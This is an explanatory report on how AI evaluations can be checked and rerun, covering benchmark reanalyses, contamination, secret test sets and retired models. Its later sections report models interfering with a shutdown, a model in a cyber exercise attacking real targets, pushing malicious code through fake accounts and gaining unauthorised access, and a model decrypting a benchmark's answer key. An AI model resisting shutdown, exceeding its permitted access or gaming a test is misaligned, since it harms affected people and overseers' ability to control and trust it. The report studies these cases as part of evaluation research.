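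Many MMLU-Pro items have become very easy for these models, so the claim that the benchmark is hard no longer holds. The claim about noise holds up better. A smaller proportion of items had a low correlation than in a comparable sample from MMLU, although different models took the two tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Some MMLU-Pro items still separate strong models from weak ones poorly, and these may have ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key.

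The paper also looks for groups of items on which the same models tend to do well. In MMLU-Pro, the four main groups seem to reflect different kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation, more than different subjects. This is only weak evidence that the benchmark tests reasoning, as its designers intended, because GPT-5 suggested the groups' labels before people revised them.

The same method gave a worse result for Task 15 of bAbI, a set of simple reasoning exercises. The task is meant to test basic deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters, which closely follow the correct answer:

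| Cluster | Items with answer "mouse" | Items with answer "cat" | Items with answer "wolf" | Items with answer "sheep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 225 | 221 | 6 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 3 | 326 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

The deduction is the same whichever animal is the answer, so the clusters suggest that models differ partly in which animal they tend to name. A model that often answers "wolf" would do well on one cluster without deducing anything. This weakens the claim that score differences reflect deductive ability, but it doesn't prove that the models can't deduce. Researchers needed the reference answers to find this, because with the scores alone they would have seen three clusters and had no way to explain them.

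Stored results can also show that a comparison depends on the choice of scaffold. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard using HAL's records. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code scored 77.8% and CORE-Agent 42.2%. With the older Opus 4.1, Claude Code scored 42.2% and CORE-Agent 51.1%. Claude Code was cheaper with both models. This comparison was possible because HAL records the scaffold and cost of each evaluation. HAL's scores are still valid, but the result for one model doesn't show which scaffold is better in general.

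### Refitting METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks that models can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-4's is about four minutes. METR (2026) reports that the horizon has doubled every 196 days over the long run, and it offers the full data for download, so outsiders can redo the statistics. They can't see most of the tasks, because only about 15% are public, according to a March research note (METR, 2026).

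Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. They started from the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_j - \beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

where p is the probability that model j completes a task that takes a person time t, α_j is the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. The function f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. METR assumes that f is a straight line, so every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian allowed any smooth curve that never falls.

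Their curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

To check whether the curve was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to about four fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. Both versions of their model did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models lie outside METR's original 95% intervals. They also found that repeated runs add less information than independent runs would. A model's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas the straight-line model with independent attempts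 predicts about 60%.

This reanalysis does not overturn METR's exponential trend. The fit does not use the models' release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth. But multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress.

The online critique *How to game the METR plot* goes further, arguing that once METR assumes this type of curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the trend. One of Nguyen and Fithian's results gives this some support. After rescaling, the abilities α_j in their preferred model nearly match METR's time horizons, so METR's chart may track general ability on these tasks more closely than it tracks task length.

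Another outside reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit the past about equally well, but their forecasts differed greatly. The post also claimed that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long because METR ignored differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. METR researchers replied in the comments that their method indirectly accounts for much of this variation, and the post's author acknowledged misdescribing it. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The claimed tenfold error is therefore doubtful, though the warning about forecasts still holds.

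The public data also limited this reanalysis, because they give a single human time for each task rather than the time of each person who attempted it. An outsider therefore cannot properly estimate how errors in these times affect the result. METR, which has the individual times, estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length.

METR has also revised its own figures. In March 2026 it removed a penalty term that had made its fitted curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. For Claude Opus 4.6, leaving out the public tasks cut the horizon from about 12 hours to about 7. METR thinks this is more likely because a few tasks can have a large effect than because of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained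 on those tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.

### Repeating HELM item by item

Other researchers have rerun old evaluations to see whether they get the same results. Batzner and colleagues ran three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 of HELM's benchmarks. They converted HELM's published records and their own to the Every Eval Ever format and compared the scores on each item. They could match the items in 39 of the 42 comparisons. The table shows the main problems and their causes.

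| Benchmark | What differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Entity-Matching | The two runs had no items in common | A newer version of a software library put the data in a different order before the random selection |
| SyntheticReasoning-Natural | Pythia's official answers were empty and scored zero; the new answers scored slightly above zero | The official answers began with a line break, which the settings treated as the end of the answer |
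| WikiFact | About 8% of scores differed for each model | The settings told the models to choose their words partly at random |

The Entity-Matching problem would have been easy to miss. Both runs used the same 1,000 item numbers, so anyone who matched items by number would have compared answers to different questions. Batzner and colleagues matched items by content hash instead and found no overlap. They confirmed the cause by running HELM with the old and new versions of the library.

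For WikiFact, simple arithmetic shows why two correct runs can disagree. If each run has a probability p of getting an item right, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With p = 4%, this is about 92%, roughly what the comparison found. Real items vary in difficulty, which makes agreement somewhat more likely, but random choice can plausibly explain most of the mismatch.

Smaller differences remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues could not identify their cause. HELM had published the individual answers and the main settings, which was enough to find most of the problems, but the team had to consult HELM's old code and run files to learn which service had run Pythia. Pythia's zero on the synthetic reasoning benchmark is not evidence about its reasoning, because the software cut off the text the model had produced.

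*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) also compares its own item-level results with HELM's. The two sets of results agreed closely on several benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, but disagreed substantially on others. In some cases one evaluation marked answers correct more often than the other. These differences don't cancel out in the average, so they can change a model's overall score.

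### Apple's unsolvable puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles of increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model had to move a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, it had to get pairs of people across a river in a small boat, under rules about who could be left with whom. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The paper took this as evidence of a fundamental limit in how these models reason.

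Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), with Anthropic's Claude Opus listed as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the models' output limits. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

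The objection about River Crossing is correct, and anyone could check it from the rules in Apple's paper. The objection about length is weaker, because the models were already failing at around ten disks, where the list of moves fits well within the 64,000-token limit. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255 and ten need 1,023. At ten tokens per move, the list for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, although the model's reasoning also uses some of the limit.

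Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Given only solvable versions of River Crossing, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in smaller steps. The results therefore contradicted Apple's claim about River Crossing and partly confirmed its observation about the Tower of Hanoi. Apple had printed the rules and prompts, which was enough for others to find the impossible puzzles and run new tests. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what current models can do.

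### Clearer shutdown instructions

The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the puzzle. In July 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown while working through a series of simple tasks. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs when its instructions did not tell it to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when they did.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test later that month with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They suspected that the models treated finishing the tasks and allowing the shutdown as conflicting instructions. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, the rate fell to zero for all three models. Palisade had described the test in enough detail, and released enough of its material, for another team to change one part of the instructions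 and keep the rest.

The behaviour that Palisade reported was real, but the rerun made self-preservation a less convincing explanation for it. Clearer instructions had stopped the behaviour in the DeepMind test. Palisade then tested more models and more versions of the instructions, and reported in September 2025 that some models still interfered even when explicitly told not to, in up to 97% of runs under some conditions. The rate depended heavily on the instruction's wording and its position in the prompt.

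### Two accounts of one incident

Disagreements about why a model behaved as it did are harder to settle when the model is closed and the test involves hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July.

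Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the exercise in 9 of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) recounts that in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

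AISI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in October. Anthropic examined the transcripts of the nine runs, one of them in depth. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also ran new tests for AISI in simulated copies of the exercise, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

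Newer Claude models attacked less often, and UK AISI found that they more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the attacks became less frequent. Better training may have made the models less willing to attack, or they may have become better at recognising a test.

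Outsiders can compare the two accounts, which both include the basic finding that Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise. This check is useful but not fully independent, because both accounts concern the same runs. Outsiders cannot tell from the published reports alone why newer models behave better. One way to find out would be to remove clues that the exercise is a test and see whether the newer models attack more often. To do this, an outsider would need the simulated exercise and access to the models without their cyber safeguards.

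Preparing logs for an outsider can uncover mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts from other cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

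## What can be released when test items must stay secret?

Evaluators who can't publish their questions can often publish a good deal about how models answered them. How much they can publish depends on why the questions are secret.

### Reasons for secrecy

The usual reason is to prevent contamination, and it expires when evaluators stop using the items.

A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack may contain answers that would directly help an attacker, and this risk does not go away with time. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold such datasets and publish how they created and validated them, with metadata and perhaps some invented examples. Evaluators can give records of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) to the developer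 or a government body, but should leave them out of public reports.

Other items contain personal information, such as patients' records, or text that the evaluator has no right to republish. Removing names may be enough to protect privacy, but republishing the text requires the rights holder's permission. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep logs secret, because a log may reveal how their agent works. Kirgis and colleagues expect benchmark creators and developers to cite contamination, trade secrets and privacy as reasons not to release logs, but think anonymised logs and restricted access for independent evaluators can meet these concerns.

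Evaluators should say why they are keeping test items secret. A one-year embargo might deal with contamination, but it would not make instructions for growing a pathogen any safer.

### How much does contamination inflate scores?

Test items can leak into training data without being copied exactly. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) also counts training examples with the same meaning as a test item, and examples from the same source, such as the other half of a randomly split benchmark. Searching the training data for exact matches would miss both kinds.

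*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a direct test of benchmark leakage on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One version, trained on 15,000 clean examples, averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of all six benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. The score rose from 21.7% to 40.0% on one set of competition mathematics problems but did not change on another. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2%, so the additional clean data helped more than the leak did.

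In ordinary training, the leaked items are a tiny fraction of the data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained dozens of models from scratch with up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test in the data. Scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. The models were very small, with at most 344 million parameters, and the larger ones benefited more from the same number of copies. A modern model might therefore need far fewer than 100.

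Contamination may distort rankings less than scores. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared models' results on the original items of four benchmarks with their results on paraphrases. A model that has memorised an item should do worse when the wording changes. But a paraphrase can also be harder than the original, and on one benchmark even uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases, so they subtracted the gap for an uncontaminated Llama 2 model. They checked this measure on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Training on the test items produced an average gap of 18.7 percentage points, while training only on the benchmarks' legitimate training questions produced a gap of −1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

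They then ranked 47 publicly released models by their scores on each version of the items. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could have detected a serious leak. When Xiao and Cheng scored deliberately contaminated models on paraphrases of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, one fell 10 places and another fell 17.

This result is more reassuring about rankings than about scores. Subtracting Llama 2's gap hides any contamination that Llama 2 shares with the other models, so the comparison doesn't show how inflated the public scores are. The 47 models are also old, mostly from the time of Llama 2 and Llama 3. When a model had trained on the paraphrases instead of the originals, the comparison missed the leak, which could be detected only with newly written items.

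Someone choosing between two models may need only their ranking, but a developer that adds safeguards when a model passes a certain score on a biology test needs that score to be accurate.

### From a single score to full release

The table lists forms of release roughly from least to most open, much as DPHEP's levels run from published tables to raw collision data.

| Form of release | What an outsider can find out | What remains unknown |
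|---|---|---|
| Headline score with uncertainty | Whether a large gap between two models could be chance | Which items the models disagree on |
| Anonymous table of right and wrong answers | Which model is better on the same items; which items separate strong models from weak ones; whether repeated attempts agree | Whether an item that every model fails is hard or has a wrong answer key |
| Scores with item descriptions | Whether a model fails mainly on one topic or on long tasks; whether it does better on older items | Whether the descriptions are accurate |
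| Redacted logs | Whether tools broke, time ran out or the model refused | Often, whether the answer was right |
| Encrypted or gated logs | For approved readers, whether an agent cheated and whether the answer key is wrong | For everybody else, whether the approved readers are right |
| Full release after an embargo | All of the above, for the models already tested | Whether later models have trained on the items |

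A headline score is not very useful without a confidence interval. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%.

An anonymous table has a row for each model and a column for each item, but no text. An outsider can also use it to compare two models item by item and estimate each item's difficulty. Xiao and Cheng's whole study needed little more than this. They ran no models and worked entirely on a laptop, using tables that other researchers had released. Those tables also show which items are paraphrases of each other. Writing the paraphrases required access to the original items, so an evaluator with a secret test could paraphrase every item itself and publish the results for both versions without the wording of either.

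However, readers can't identify a wrong answer key from an anonymous table. They can see that strong models do worse than weak ones on an item, but the cause might be a wrong key, ambiguous wording or a trap that catches only strong models. Kirgis and colleagues needed the full prompts, the airline's rules, the logs and the reference answers to find the flawed τ-Bench tasks.

Descriptions of the secret items let outsiders ask more specific questions. METR's data include the time a person needs for each task, which was enough for outsiders to refit its time horizons even though most of the tasks are private. The date an item was written would help outsiders check for contamination, because a model can't have trained on an item that didn't exist at the time. Very detailed descriptions can give the item away, so evaluators may have to use broad categories.

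Evaluators could remove all the text from a log and keep the sequence of events, including which tool the agent called, whether the call failed, how long it took and how many tokens the model produced. This would reveal some faults. In the HELM rerun, for example, Pythia scored zero on one benchmark because its recorded answers were empty, and a list of answer lengths would have shown that. But anyone who suspects an agent of cheating would need to read the removed text to see what it did.

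Encryption protects a log only if the evaluator controls the key. The answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, are online in encrypted form, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* reports that the key was in the public source code. During an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, according to OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026). Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the version of the test that used several agents. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Encryption with a published key can keep answers out of training data that a company collects automatically, but it won't stop a person or an agent who looks for them.

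Gated access means the evaluator decides who may read the material. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests that researchers register, agree to terms on permitted uses and redistribution, and verify their identity where necessary. It also suggests releasing items after a fixed embargo, such as one evaluation cycle, on a schedule the evaluators announce in advance. An embargo works only if someone has kept the records. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, tells evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to keep full logs, along with the model version, provider and settings.

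### How responses leak their items

Withholding the questions isn't enough if the responses reveal them. A model that solves a mathematics problem usually begins by restating it. An agent may paste part of the task into a search engine, and a grader that explains its decision may quote the reference answer. Responses to a biosecurity test can also be more dangerous than the questions.

Even single-letter answers can reveal the answer key if they are released with their scores. If a model answered B and was right, the key is B. If an item has four options and models were wrong with A, C and D, the key must also be B.

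A table with no responses is safer, but a model's owner may be able to use it to recover part of the answer key. When evaluators test a closed model over the internet, the owner's computers receive every question and produce every answer. If the owner has kept those records and the table lists the items in the same order, the owner can match the two and learn which answers were right. For a model that scored 80%, this confirms 80% of the answer key. Shuffling the table's columns makes the matching harder.

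Headline scores can reveal correct answers too, if competitors can submit without limit. A competitor can change the answer to one item, submit again and see whether the score goes up. Limiting the number of submissions or rounding scores to the nearest few points slows this down.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. It has 338 problems, of which 12 are public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Readers can see how the test works by reading models' logs on the public problems, but the published scores come from the private problems.

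The mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had to keep them confidential and not even email about them. Many assumed that no AI company would see the problems. On 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, a new version of the FrontierMath paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, then complained that many contributors had not known about this. A member of Epoch AI's staff replied that a contract had prevented the group from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3, and that the group should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but had made a "verbal agreement" not to train on them.

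One contributor asked how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept such an agreement, even a written one. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems, by testing many small or unfinished models on them and keeping whatever changes raised the score. OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide the development of o1 or o3.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or answers. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions for a holdout set of 50 problems. The first reply on LessWrong had described this set as if it already existed, while Epoch AI's lead mathematician said it was still in development, which matched the later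 statement.

The arrangement risked the kind of contamination that changes rankings, because one developer could see answers that its competitors could not. A holdout is a better safeguard than a promise because Epoch AI can compare a model's success on the held-out problems with its success on the rest. But 50 held-out problems allow only a rough check. If a model solves about 40% of problems, and the other group has 250, the gap must reach about 15 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The two groups must also be equally difficult.

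Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery of errors in the test items. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%. Few outsiders could have found these errors, because they could not see the problems, and an anonymous table would not have helped much.

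Such errors can change a score substantially. If a third of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and no model matches them, a model with a reported score of 40% has solved 60% of the problems whose reference answers are correct.

Publishing a small random sample would have given a useful warning. In a sample of 12 from the original 350 problems, about five would have had errors, and the chance that none would is well under 1%. The sample has to be random because people picking by hand naturally choose their best problems. Someone also has to check the sample. For problems like these, that can take an expert hours per problem, although AI can now do much of the work.

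### Other private test sets

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, has public, semi-private and private sets. The organisers test commercial models on the semi-private set over the internet, so the companies' computers receive the puzzles. Entries to the main competition run offline on the private set, so those puzzles stay under the organisers' control. Commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about whether a company would search its records for test questions, and one noted that OpenAI offers some customers a service that keeps no such records. NIST (2026) describes a programme that tests volunteers' models on unseen data in an isolated environment.

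Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Its creators published 2,500 questions and kept others private to detect overfitting. *Search-Time Contamination* points out that an agent with web access may find the public questions and answers online while taking the test, even if it never trained on them. The private questions avoid this problem, and a model that does much worse on them than on the public ones should be examined more closely. But the OpenEval paper warns that this comparison must account for differences in difficulty and content between the two sets.

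The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Its creators keep the questions off the public internet but have published results. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities. The comparison with experts makes the score much more informative to a reader who can't see the questions. That reader still has to trust the answer key, and would need to know who checked it and how often the checkers disagreed.

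### Does releasing items make contamination worse?

The objection to item-level release is that the more test material is online, the more of it models will train on. The OpenEval paper replies that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers who know which items exist can filter them out of their training data. Outsiders who have the items and the models' responses can look for signs of memorisation and question a developer's claim to have filtered properly. The paper also accepts holdouts, gated access and embargoes, but acknowledges that their effectiveness has yet to be established in practice.

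Filtering depends on the developer's goodwill and works best on exact copies. ISED also notes that a developer can use published items as a pattern to generate similar training examples. It concludes that evaluators therefore have to withhold a large proportion of the test to reduce the risk substantially.

The reply is convincing for older benchmarks such as MMLU. Their items and answers have been online for years, so publishing models' responses adds little to the risk and lets outsiders find faulty items. The reply is also convincing for items that a program can generate in large numbers, because evaluators can publish one batch and test the next model on another.

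The objection is stronger for a new test with expensive items. FrontierMath would have lost much of its value if Epoch AI had published everything in 2024, but its errors show the harm in withholding nearly everything. A better compromise would be to publish an anonymous table and a random sample of items immediately, give independent checkers access to the rest, and release everything once the test becomes too easy.

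Neither argument settles the case of hazardous items, for which gated access is probably as far as evaluators can go.

Some tests don't need secret items because nobody knows the answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that were still open in August 2026. The problems are public and stated precisely in the language of Lean, a proof checker that can verify a solution without an answer key. A developer can train on the questions, but there are no solutions to leak until somebody finds one. Once a proof is published, that problem is no longer useful for testing later models.

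## What can be retested when the model is closed or retired?

In 2025 Palisade Research and Google DeepMind tested whether OpenAI's o3 would interfere with a shutdown, and the results depended on how they worded the instructions. On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will stop serving o3 through its standard interface. After that, anyone who thinks of another wording can read the published results but can't test the new wording on o3.

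### What stops a rerun

Outsiders use a closed model through its owner's API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. The owner decides which settings work. For example, evaluators often set the temperature to 0 to make answers less random, but according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets the temperature. Anthropic's newer models reject unusual values even with earlier API versions. To repeat an old test at its original temperature, an evaluator therefore needs both an old API version and an old model.

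Some experiments fine-tune a closed model (train it further on new examples) and then test how its behaviour has changed. From 6 January 2027, even existing customers of OpenAI's self-serve platform won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs. Companies may also hide a model's reasoning or show only a summary. An outsider can then compare the model's answers in two runs, but can't check whether it wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test.

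The model behind an API can also change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, developed a cheap way to detect this. They send a model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate a little even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a computer processes several users' requests together. Chauvin and colleagues therefore take several samples at two different times and calculate

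$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where the two terms are token i's average log probability in the first and second set of samples, and n is the number of tokens. They then shuffle the samples between the sets many times. If S is rarely as large after shuffling as before, something has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints (addresses that each serve one model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 likely changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 changes per endpoint per year. At a rate of one change a year, there is about a 40% chance that the model or its software will change at least once between two tests six months apart. A detected change might be new weights or just new hardware, and it might not affect a benchmark score.

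Hourly monitoring using log probabilities costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts for which two outputs are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model becomes visible. Such monitoring can show an outsider that two runs may not be comparable, but it can't restore the earlier version.

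Retirement ends access to a model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2026, a year after the date in the model's name, and will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. The comparison of two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard used both models, so nobody can now repeat it in full through Anthropic's own API. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they serve, which may give researchers a little more time.

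If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't check a claim about it unless the company gives them access.

### What can stored logs replace?

| Question about an old test | Are the logs enough? |
|---|---|
| Would a better grader give a different score? | Yes, if they contain the full responses |
| Were some of the tasks faulty? | Yes, together with the tasks' rules and reference answers |
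| Did the agent cheat? | Often, unless the only evidence is in hidden reasoning |
| Would another temperature change the score? | Only for very short answers with recorded probabilities |
| Would clearer instructions change the behaviour? | No |
| Would the model do better with another scaffold? | No |

A grader marks existing responses, so an outsider can replace the grader years later. This may become necessary because many graders are closed models that will themselves be retired. The outsider should then regrade every model's responses with the new grader, since mixing old and new grades could make one model look better than another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep the grader's logs as well as those of the model under test.

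Temperature is a partial exception to the need for a rerun. If a model gives option i the probability p_i at a temperature of 1, then its probability at temperature T is

$$P_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model must choose one of four letters, and the log gives their probabilities as 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. We can calculate from these numbers, without running the model, that it would choose the first letter 68% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. The same calculation rarely helps with a long answer, because one different word near the beginning can lead to text that isn't in the log.

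Testing a changed prompt also requires the original model, for the same reason. If clearer instructions would have changed an agent's first action, the rest of the old log describes events that would not have happened. Running the new prompt on a newer model doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as a replacement for o3. That may suit a company that needs working software, but GPT-6.1 Sol's behaviour is weak evidence of why o3 interfered with a shutdown.

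### Who keeps the old weights?

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The promise also covers models it uses significantly inside the company from then on. The company will store a report with each retired model's weights, including an interview with the model about its development and use.

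Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. The company acknowledges that retiring models restricts research, but says the cost and complexity of serving models rise roughly in proportion to their number. It hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. The blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic also arrange for someone else to look after the weights if the company ceases to exist.

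Claude Opus 3 is an exception because researchers can still run new tests on it, as long as Anthropic continues to permit it. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others by request through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant requests liberally, but it makes no similar commitment for other models.

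On its retirement page, OpenAI does not promise to preserve weights, but it says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date. This might work for a large customer, but probably not for a doctoral student who needs 100 runs.

Some users want OpenAI to release the weights of GPT-4o, which it removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes a proposal that one of these users published in October. The user asked OpenAI to adopt an archive policy for retired models and to release GPT-4o's weights, but did not ask for the training data or methods. The campaigners mostly miss the model's manner, but a release would also let researchers rerun old tests without OpenAI's help. However, it would let anyone remove the model's safeguards, which is a stronger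 objection for more capable models.

A model's weights alone may not be enough to repeat an old result. The company would also have to keep the software that ran the model and any hidden instructions it added to users' prompts, much as ATLAS archives its analyses in containers.

### Asking the owner to run the test

In RECAST, an experiment runs its archived analysis on a signal supplied by an outsider. This suggests a way to retest an AI model without releasing it, which could be called owner-run reanalysis. An outsider would send an AI company test items, a grader or a changed condition, and the company would run the request on its stored model and return the agreed outputs. The comparison with RECAST is new, but AI companies have already tried parts of this arrangement.

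Suppose a researcher wants OpenAI to repeat the shutdown test on o3 with the key instruction in a different place. The request would contain the prompts, the exact version of the harness, the settings, the number of runs and the rule for deciding whether the model interfered. The researcher should also register the request publicly, so that the company can't ignore it without anyone else knowing. If the prompts are secret, the researcher can publish a hash of them to prove later what the request contained.

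The company would then consider safety, legal problems and cost. It would have good reason to refuse some requests, such as a hacking test that requires switching off safeguards. But it could also refuse because it expects an embarrassing result. ATLAS has the same power over requests to recast its searches. A deadline and a published reason for each refusal would at least let outsiders see how a company uses this power.

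The researcher would have to trust the company to use the right model and settings, though a control test can catch some mistakes. When ATLAS recast its search for displaced jets, it first reproduced limits from the original paper, and OpenAI could likewise repeat the old shutdown test alongside the new one. If nothing has changed, the result of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown should rarely differ from Palisade's 79% by more than about 11 percentage points. A larger gap would be a warning sign, but a smaller one would be only weak reassurance, because two versions of a model may behave alike on one test.

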